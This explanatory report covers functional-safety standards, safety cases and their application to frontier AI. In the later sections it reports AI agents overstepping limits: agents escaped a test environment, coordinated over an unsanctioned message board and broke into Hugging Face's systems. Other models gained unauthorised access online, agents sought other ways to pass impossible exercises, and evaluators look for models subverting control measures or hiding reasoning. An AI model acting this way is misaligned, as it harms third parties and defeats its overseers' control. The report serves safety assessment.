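IEC 61508 advises against one use of AI, fault correction, at all but the lowest safety integrity level (SIL), though people often say it bans AI from safety functions. The standard's part on software contains tables that rate techniques at each SIL. In the 1997 draft (IEC 1997), the table on software architecture has a row called "Artificial intelligence - fault correction", with no recommendation for or against at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial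 Intelligence* confirms that the 2010 edition has the same ratings.

A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but should explain why in the safety plan and agree the reasons with the assessor. The row covers only one use of AI, correcting faults while the system runs. It dates from the 1990s, when "artificial intelligence" in a standard may well have meant expert systems. Analog Devices quotes a more favourable passage from another part of the 2010 edition, according to which AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

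The next row of the 1997 table, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same ratings. ISO and IEC's later report on AI gives changing weights through active learning as an example of dynamic reconfiguration. An adaptive network above SIL 1 could therefore need two justifications, while a fixed network needs at most one.

Lundteigen nevertheless reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI, and this reading is reasonable even without that one row. The standard also lists properties that safety software should have, and Lundteigen identifies four that are hard to achieve with a trained model: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. They are hard to achieve for much the same reasons as under DO-178. A developer might persuade an assessor to accept a "not recommended" technique, but would still have to show that the software has these properties.

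### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject, TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is informative, so nobody can certify a product against it. It sorts AI in two ways. The first is by how well existing methods can assure it:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
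- Class II covers technology for which those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that fill the gap.
- Class III covers technology for which no known methods reduce the risk far enough.

Parts of the same product can belong to different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

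The second way is by what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | May it learn in operation? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | No |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but not making its decisions (for example, diagnostics) | No |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing a safety system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
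| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Yes |

The example given for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as in the case of the learned controller and the pressure vessel. The distillation column's controller would probably also be at level C, unless its owners could show that it doesn't affect how often the shutdown system must act. According to the report, Class II technology at this level needs additional requirements, and no adequate set of requirements is known for Class III. This is stricter than the older practice of assuming 0.1 failures a year without examining what is inside the controller. The stricter approach is sensible because the 0.1 figure comes from experience with conventional controllers.

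A weakness of these classes is that an engineer can't look up a network's class at the start of a project. A model is in Class II if someone can identify methods that make it safe enough, and in Class III if nobody can, so the engineer has to work out most of the safety argument before deciding the class.

An annex assesses whether each technique in IEC 61508 suits AI. Many do, including testing against a target probability and recording operating data. Coding standards suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system. The annex uses pedestrian detection to show why specifications are hard to write. To make a requirement to detect every pedestrian precise, someone would have to define all the possible cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. For AI fault correction, the annex notes only that the entry is under review.

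The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is an unfinished technical specification whose first part is titled "Requirements". According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I software, and Class II software if the developer meets the additional requirements of TS 22440. A developer could then use a Class II network in a safety function by following published requirements instead of arguing against a table entry. Class III software would still have no such route, though the SIL concept could apply to the hardware that runs it.

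Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC had not published it by early December. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If TS 22440 is published after the new edition, the edition will at first refer developers of Class II software to requirements they can't yet use.

### Inside the shutdown system

No known public record shows that anyone had certified a learned function as the decision logic of a process plant's shutdown system by December 2026. The standards are one reason, and low demand is another. In Lundteigen's sample requirements, the software has to trip a reactor on high pressure within 500 milliseconds, using two-out-of-three voting on the pressure sensors. A few lines of code can do that, and a neural network would make the function harder to verify without improving it.

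In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expect AI to become part of a safety function only "in rare cases". Those cases would require steps that existing standards don't cover, for preparing data, training, and monitoring changes in the inputs. They also show a form of runtime assurance adapted from TR 5469. They see more immediate uses for AI in the work around safety functions, such as finding conflicting assumptions in hazard analyses and classifying failure reports.

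Detection is a more promising use for neural networks, because no simple threshold separates a flame from sunlight or a hot engine. Industrial flame detectors with trained networks are already on sale, and General Monitors, an American manufacturer, has advertised one for use in SIL-rated functions. Because a flame detector can trigger a shutdown, these detectors are the closest thing the industry has to a learned safety function. But a certificate for a detector covers the whole device, including its electronics and self-tests, and no known public document explains how an assessor judged the network. Such a certificate therefore does not amount to general acceptance of neural networks at that level.

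Testing could support a claim for a detector like this. To show at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one fire in 100, which is enough for SIL 2, a laboratory needs about 300 test fires without a miss. SIL 3 would take about 3,000. The test fires would have to represent those in a real plant, including fires that are partly hidden or seen through steam.

Manufacturers can also use field experience, but this takes much longer. Lundteigen reports that Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications before a device counts as proven in use. A thousand detectors would need 3.4 years to reach that total, and retraining the network, like any software upgrade, could invalidate the data.

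In Britain, a company can argue from first principles that a system is safe where no accepted standard or code of practice exists, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The guidance, to which a former Health and Safety Executive inspector contributed, finds no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI and warns that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law. A company that wants a learned function inside its shutdown system would therefore have to build most of the safety argument itself.

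## Safety cases, from adaptive controllers to frontier models

A company with no accepted standard to follow has to write its own argument that its system is safe. British engineers call this a safety case. Their nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Offshore oil companies have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, following a fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. By 2003 engineers were proposing them for neural networks. Since 2024, AI companies and government researchers have tried to extend them to general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

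### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about one system in one use, such as "this gauge is acceptably safe for showing the crew how much fuel is in the wing tank". The writer divides this claim into narrower ones until each can be supported with evidence such as a proof, a test result or a maintenance record. The writer must also explain why the evidence supports each narrow claim and why the narrow claims together establish the broad one, and list the assumptions.

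The committee behind a standard like DO-178 has done this reasoning itself and publishes mainly a list of the evidence it wants. Rushby asks, for instance, whether DO-178 requires MC/DC coverage as evidence of good tests or of good requirements. The made-up fuel gauge reached full coverage with one test, even though its reading had a spike of half a tank. In a safety case, the gauge's developer would have to write down what the coverage figure was supposed to show, and a reviewer could see that it didn't show it.

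But the developer also chooses what to argue, and may choose badly. Rushby concedes that a prescriptive standard at least sets a floor.

### Kurd and Kelly's criteria

Kurd and Kelly, of the University of York, worked out the top of such an argument for neural networks in 2003, in *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*. They argue that a network is acceptably safe for its job if it meets four goals:

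- It computes the intended function, or a part of that function that is safe to use alone.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning doesn't spoil what it already does correctly.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It produces no hazardous outputs.

Kurd and Kelly complain that most earlier work offered only good test scores, and they want developers to analyse the inside of the network as well. They also want the safety argument to focus on the finished network rather than the process that produced it, much as the FAA now does.

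In 2004 they proposed a constrained network that is easier to analyse. They based it on a fuzzy self-organising map, a network whose behaviour engineers can write out as readable rules. A simplified fuel gauge might have the rules "if the reading is low, the tank is about 10% full" and "if the reading is medium, the tank is about 45% full". A reading that counts as 60% low and 40% medium gives

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 45 = 24\%$$

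Suppose the engineers let training move the 10 only between 5 and 15, and the 45 only between 40 and 50. The output for this reading must then stay between 19% and 29%, whatever the network learns. The engineers would get those limits from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm.

This answers the objection that nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. The drawback is the number of rules. Five inputs, each divided into five ranges, can produce 3,125 combinations, and someone has to justify the limits for each. An image has far too many inputs for this approach.

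### One argument for a small network

The retrained fuel gauge from the discussion of error bounds is small enough for a complete example. Its engineers proved that its output stays within 0.01 of the correct answer, $\tanh(x)$. The table applies Kurd and Kelly's goals to the gauge.

| Claim | Evidence | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The output is within 0.01 of $\tanh(x)$ for every reading from 0 to 1 | 126 test points and a limit on how fast the error can change | Nothing here shows that $\tanh(x)$ describes the real tank |
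| The same reading always gives the same output | Fixed weights, which the computer checks at start-up | The proof assumes exact arithmetic and leaves a margin of 0.0003 for rounding |
| A faulty probe doesn't mislead the crew | The program rejects readings outside 0 to 1 | A probe stuck at 0.6 looks healthy |
| The display never shows a hazardous value | The program caps the output at a full tank | Half a tank is a hazardous value if the tank is nearly empty |

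Engineers can close most of these gaps. Typical rounding errors are thousands of times smaller than 0.0003, and a second probe would usually reveal a stuck one. The gap in the first row takes more work to close, because someone has to fill a real tank to known levels, tilt it and compare. That row would be empty for a network that reads camera images, because such a network has no formula to match.

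The four claims also do not establish the conclusion, because a gauge that goes blank whenever it detects a fault satisfies all four. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 took off with blank fuel gauges. Staff had calculated the fuel by hand and confused pounds with kilograms, and the aircraft ran out of fuel in mid-air. The safety case therefore needs another claim about what the crew will do without a gauge.

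Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step of an argument to be deductive, so that if the narrow claims are true, the broad one must be too. They accept that this can require additional evidence. For the gauge, the argument would need a further claim that the list covers every way the gauge could contribute to an accident. The evidence for that claim would be a hazard analysis, which can cover only the hazards the engineers think of.

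### Rushby's proposal for adaptive systems

Controllers like the F-15's can't meet DO-178B's demand for a complete specification. Rushby argued in 2009 that this demand concerns correctness, which is separate from safety. System engineers look for hazards in a description of the design, and the software must then match that description exactly so that it adds no new hazards. Rushby proposed checking directly that the software keeps the aircraft safe, without requiring an exact match.

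If a controller adapts all the time, Rushby suggests proving that it is safe for any values of the learned parameters. Learning then affects only how well the aircraft flies. If it adapts only in an emergency, the main danger is that it starts adapting when nothing is wrong. Let $f$ be the share of flights that need the adaptive mode, $c$ the cost of entering it wrongly, and $P$ the probability that the monitor has a flaw that lets this happen. Rushby bounds this part of the risk by

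$$(1-f) \times c \times P$$

Suppose that one flight in ten million needs the adaptive mode, and that entering it wrongly destroys the aircraft one time in 100. The mode can save at most one aircraft in ten million flights. If $P$ is the probability that the monitor is flawed, the mode is sure to do more good than harm only if $0.01 \times P$ is below $10^{-7}$. Assessors would therefore have to be more than 99.999% confident that the monitor has no such flaw. The formula is cautious because it assumes that a flawed monitor triggers on every flight. Rushby thinks the most likely flaw is in the safety case itself, which would lead engineers to build a monitor that works perfectly but checks the wrong thing.

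He suggests basing the monitor's checks on the assumptions in the safety case, because the individual requirements are too narrow and a system can satisfy nearly all of them while in serious trouble. The gauge's safety case might assume, for example, that its two probes agree within 2%, which a few lines of code can check. Some other assumptions, such as those about the shape of a bent wing, are harder to check with sensors.

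### AMLAS

In 2021, researchers at York published a fuller method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages: defining the network's role, setting its safety requirements, collecting data, training, verification and installation. Most of this resembles EASA's learning assurance, but AMLAS also provides a template argument for each stage. For example, a team that considers 5,000 night-time images enough has to write down why. AMLAS sets no pass mark, so a reviewer has to judge whether the reason is sound.

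Borg and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case in 2022 for a system that brakes a car when a camera detects a pedestrian. The system ran only in a simulator, so their safety case is a useful worked example but doesn't show that the method would satisfy a regulator.

### The Nimrod, and other reasons for doubt

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft type a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry reported in 2009 that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the safety case without checking it properly. Nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for over 30 years.

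Nancy Leveson of MIT considers this kind of confirmation bias a general problem with safety cases. People asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports that conclusion, so she would rather they tried to show that the system is unsafe.

Weak review is a related problem. Rushby mentions that John Knight of the University of Virginia found flaws in several example safety cases. Large arguments can look plausible and still contain errors, Rushby writes, and diagrams make it easier to read an argument without checking it. Even if a safety case depends on 100 independent claims that are each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%.

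Defenders of safety cases have suggested several remedies. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that the operator writes itself, and proposed renaming them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Bloomfield and Rushby want writers to search for reasons to doubt each claim and record them with the answers.

Rushby's own remedy in 2009 was to check a simplified version of the argument with a solver. He tried this on a self-checking pair, in which two computers do the same calculation and a checker compares the results. The solver kept finding counterexamples until he had stated three assumptions. One was that two faulty computers never give the same wrong answer, but two copies of one trained network would. A solver can expose a missing assumption like this, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

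These remedies are sensible, although, as with DO-178, there is little evidence that they reduce accidents.

### Templates for frontier AI

The best-known early proposals to use safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) came out in 2024. Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent one, the model would not cause one even if it could, or a more trusted AI system judges it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Britain's AI Security Institute then published templates, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies.

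In one template, the developer argues that a model cannot give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks. They list the ways the model could help, set tasks that represent them, and show that the model fails these tasks even when experts try hard to get good results from it. This argument no longer works once a model passes the tasks. That has happened at the frontier, since in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

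A later sketch bases the safety case on safeguards instead. Testers have a model try its best to get past them, measure how often it succeeds and extrapolate cautiously to real use. This is closer to runtime assurance, but the extrapolation assumes that the model tried its best in the test.

Feakins and colleagues, assurance engineers at York, object that the templates mostly begin when the model is finished. They write that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not merely because test aircraft don't crash. A safety case should cover a system from its first design to its retirement. They also fault one template for supporting the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. In their view, if the templates share only the name with safety cases in other industries, the success of those safety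 cases is no reason to use the templates for AI.

The objection about timing is the strongest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. But records of careful decisions are weaker evidence for a model than for an aircraft wing, because an engineer can predict that a thicker spar will let the wing bear more load, whereas developers can't yet predict a model's behaviour nearly as well from their choice of training data.

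Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear software, argued in 2023 that AI developers confuse safety with alignment. An aligned model does what its developers intend, but it can still be dangerous. She proposed assessing general-purpose models for one operational design domain at a time. A safety case for a model that summarises maintenance logs would then be feasible, but it wouldn't cover using the same model for medical advice.

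In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby worry that AI developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and lack theories for predicting its behaviour. In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they conclude that thoroughly understanding AI models is infeasible, and would put as much trust as possible in simpler systems that guard them.

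Safety cases also have critics within AI safety. Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing them makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development, and that he is really describing "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision already made. Their reply is fair, but the Nimrod's safety case was also meant to be a proper one.

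### OpenAI's version

In September 2026, after the break-in, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. Because they apply during training, they partly address the objection that safety cases for AI start too late.

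OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's development and use into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice. OpenAI therefore writes the safety case, reviews it and decides whether it is adequate.

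### Who can refuse

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own engineers do much of the checking, but the FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft. The arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, and in 2020 Congress barred managers from interfering with these engineers' work. As Downer points out, regulators mostly judge people, and the FAA has had decades to learn whose judgement to trust.

Anthropic's main outside checker is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic can't publish all its evidence, partly because some could help malicious users, so the evaluators are to examine it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require redactions. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss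 of control*, it accepts no payment for this work.

The first results came out on 5 November. Anthropic had written a report on the risks of using AI to automate its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR, an outside reviewer, publicly questioned part of the company's argument, which QinetiQ did not do with the Nimrod safety case.

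However, other readers can't check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could report the redactions and state its overall conclusions. A safety case is supposed to let a reviewer trace each claim to its evidence, and here only METR and Anthropic can do that.

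Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is hard to answer, because bank supervisors work for a regulator that can give the bank orders. METR is arguably more independent than an engineer on Boeing's payroll, but it can't refuse approval, and it doesn't report to a regulator that can.

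OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims the team will assess:

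- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during use by staff.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These four claims would fit well into a safety case, and writing them out shows that two of them depend heavily on the last. If a model can hide its reasoning, clean test results and clean logs count for much less, so the four claims are not independent evidence.

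Transluce's assessors work under tighter limits at OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they can read safety case documentation for six weeks, but OpenAI approves the assessors and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, and the board committee receives its full report.

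In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to give assessors deeper access over time.

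| | Who chooses the checkers | What they can do if the argument is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, United States | The manufacturer employs many of them, and the FAA approves them | The FAA can refuse the certificate |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Publish their conclusions, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Publish findings on released models, with redactions, and complain to the board committee |

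An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit after the fact is still a much weaker power than the FAA's. Auditors will also need a standard to audit against, and the field has no equivalent of DO-178. OpenAI supports two California bills, one on standards for AI auditors and one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments.

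## Which technical arguments carry over to general-purpose AI

A safety case for an AI model needs technical evidence. The arguments that engineers developed for gauges, controllers and sensor checks could supply some, but each has a precondition that may not hold for a language model working as an agent. In an agent, a program gives the model text, and the model writes a continuation that may include a command, such as to run code or open a web page. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, sometimes for thousands of rounds.

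| Argument | What it needs | Does an open-ended agent meet this? | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound against a trusted function | A right answer for every input | No | Tasks whose answers a program can check |
| Proof of a property | A precise property and a manageable problem | Rarely | Code that the model writes, and the software around it |
| Limited operating domain | Stated conditions that the system stays within | Only if other software enforces them | Narrow jobs with few tools |
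| Frozen configuration | The same behaviour after testing as before | The weights stay fixed, the behaviour doesn't | Short tasks with fixed instructions and no memory |
| Monitor and back-up | A simple test for danger, and a safe state | It can often stop safely, but danger is hard to detect | Limits on files, network access or spending |
| Separate protection layer | Independence from the controller | Doubtful | Equipment that the agent cannot reach |
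| Failure-rate testing | Tests that represent real use | Doubtful | Moderate failure rates on routine tasks |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested several of these preconditions. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises in environments meant to be closed and separate. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face (OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible, and agents given these looked for other ways to get a passing score.

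### Checking the answer instead of the model

Bounding the fuel gauge's error required a right answer for every input, and few enough inputs to cover with a grid. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so even a prompt of 100 tokens has $10^{500}$ possible forms. That is far too many to cover with a grid, although most are gibberish. And even for a sensible request such as "reply to this complaint", nobody could write down a function that gives the right reply.

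For some tasks, however, a program can check an answer much more easily than it could produce one. The sorting example for the Simplex design relied on this, and mathematical proof is a more valuable case. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because a small verified checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This argument doesn't depend on the model's weights or training, so it should hold for much more capable models too.

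The weak point is the statement to be proved. Suppose an agent has to write a sorting program and prove it correct, and the only requirement is that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. Someone has to notice that the output must also contain the same items as the input.

Outside mathematics and software, a program can often check part of a model's answer. If a model proposes a route for an aircraft, conventional software can check the fuel reserve and the height above terrain, and the crew can keep the old route if the new one fails. Engineers could develop that checker to DO-178 without claiming anything about the model. The safety argument would cover only the hazards that the software checks for.

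*Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of stronger guarantees, describes replacing a neural network with ordinary software. In the talk's example, an automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same job. The researchers then proved, in the Dafny language, that the program adds any numbers correctly. This removes the traceability problem, because the program can be traced to a requirement. The speaker calls it a toy example, and the approach works only if the network's method is simple enough to write out as a program.

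Recent experience with large models is discouraging on that point. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how models work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that can help safety work within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as Smith and several colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

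### Proofs about the software around a model

An AI agent runs inside conventional software, which controls which files it can open, which networks it can reach and whether it keeps running. Engineers can write requirements for this software and prove that it meets them, but until recently the work was too slow for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

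Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists an October 2026 report, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, on a joint project with the company Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. This is probably the best news for assurance in this area, because it greatly reduces the work needed to make an argument that is already accepted.

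Each proof has a limited scope. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread and the input stays below a set size. A proof about a library also doesn't cover how people set it up. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models could reach the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Verified libraries would not have prevented that. Engineers would have had to include the configuration in the proof or check it separately before each run.

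### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, as well as about its software. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
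- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

The Stanford fuel gauge had all three: a simulated tank, a limit on the error and a solver. Clark Barrett, who helped create the Reluplex solver, is a co-author.

Their main argument is that testing can't give enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

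"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 5, where the proof holds in every possible world. It places hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. At Level 4, someone has verified that the model follows from the laws of physics, but the Stanford tank model fixed the wing halfway between two shapes. That model looks more like Level 3, which covers models audited by human experts. The proofs about the aircraft taxiing controller relied on a network that generates camera images, and that network would be Level 1.

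Safety specifications also range from none to one that encodes everything humans might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even "never give harmful advice" is hard to formalise. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding advice that the model "believes" to be harmful doesn't help much, because nobody can reliably extract a model's beliefs.

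Critics mostly attack the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. It adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades and that leading advocates have mostly dismissed them.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology, where a guarantee would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other safety work. Developers who built only verified tools would also fall behind competitors with generally capable AI.

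Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection about complexity and gave several replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps still holds in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For an agent that takes 10,000 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million gives a 99% chance of completing the task without an error. Reducing the chance of an error to one in a billion for the whole task would require an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-13}$. The formula is correct, but it provides no way to establish such a number for a model of human behaviour or the economy.

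They suggest instead requiring the proof to hold for every human behaviour in a stated set. Choosing the set is difficult. Bak and Tran's proof about collision avoidance, for example, did not cover intruder aircraft that turn.

The July incident is evidence against another reply, which is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. The agents broke into another company's systems even though METR found that they were wrong about how their exercises would be scored and learned partly by trial and error, with some risking failure in order to gather information for the rest. An attacker can keep trying until one plan works, so it doesn't need as accurate a world model as a proof does, since a proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

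Their most persuasive reply is that every safety argument makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some arguments need far fewer assumptions. A relief valve's designers need to know the pressures and flows in one vessel, but not why the controller let the pressure rise.

The advocates' legal proposal also goes beyond what aviation requires. *Provably Safe AI* argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, much as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. DO-178 sets no failure rate for software. Companies can use trials to measure a drug's common side effects, but not to confirm that a failure happens no more than once in a billion hours.

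The record in aviation supports the advocates when a system is narrow, engineers understand its physics, and they can write down the properties it must have. The critics are right about open-ended agents, at least for now. Progress in theorem proving will make the verifier much stronger, but other parts of the problem have always been harder.

### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

Aviation regulators want networks with frozen weights so that test results stay valid. The July agents were running in an evaluation, so their weights were presumably frozen too, but their behaviour still changed a great deal. An agent's next output depends on all the text in its context, which grows as the agent reads more.

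One agent set up a shared message board and recorded its findings there. About ten hours later, another agent assigned the same exercise read them and began to coordinate hundreds of others. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents using the board were taking part in the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. These agents could learn by reading, without the weight changes that the F-15's network needed. Testing each agent alone, with no messages to read, could not have shown what they would do together.

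The argument works better for short, separate tasks. Suppose an airline uses a model to sort maintenance reports into ten categories. The model's version and instructions are fixed, and it keeps no memory of earlier reports. Engineers can also turn off the random choice of words. The model then behaves much like any other fixed network, and engineers can test a new version on the same set of old reports before it replaces the current one.

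During training, the weights do change, and the agents may already have access to tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the METR investigation, cites OpenAI's own account that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. An aircraft maker can train a network on the ground and consider its effects later, but the developer of an agent needs some assurance before training starts.

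### A domain that the agent can leave

Daedalean's landing system could end up outside its operational design domain if the light faded or the pilot flew somewhere unsuitable, but not through anything the network did. An agent with tools can change its own operating conditions, for instance by opening a web page or starting another program, so a written list of conditions doesn't constrain it unless something enforces the list.

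Two of the 2026 incidents show different ways this can fail. In Anthropic's tests, the environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet but was misconfigured. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so only the model's own behaviour could have kept it within bounds, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. In both cases, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards to let testers measure their abilities, so the incidents don't show how often a released model would do this.

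The domain also expands as a developer puts a model to use. In OpenAI's research stage, a model runs in a closed environment. When staff start using it for their work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk and relies less on isolation from then on. Good behavior in the closed environment is weak evidence about the next stage, because the model had no such access to misuse.

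A narrow deployment avoids most of this. If a model only summarises maintenance logs and has no tools, its developers can list the kinds of log it will receive and test it on each kind. Its worst output is a misleading summary. That may be dangerous if a mechanic trusts it, but engineers know how to analyse that kind of hazard.

### Stopping is easier than detecting

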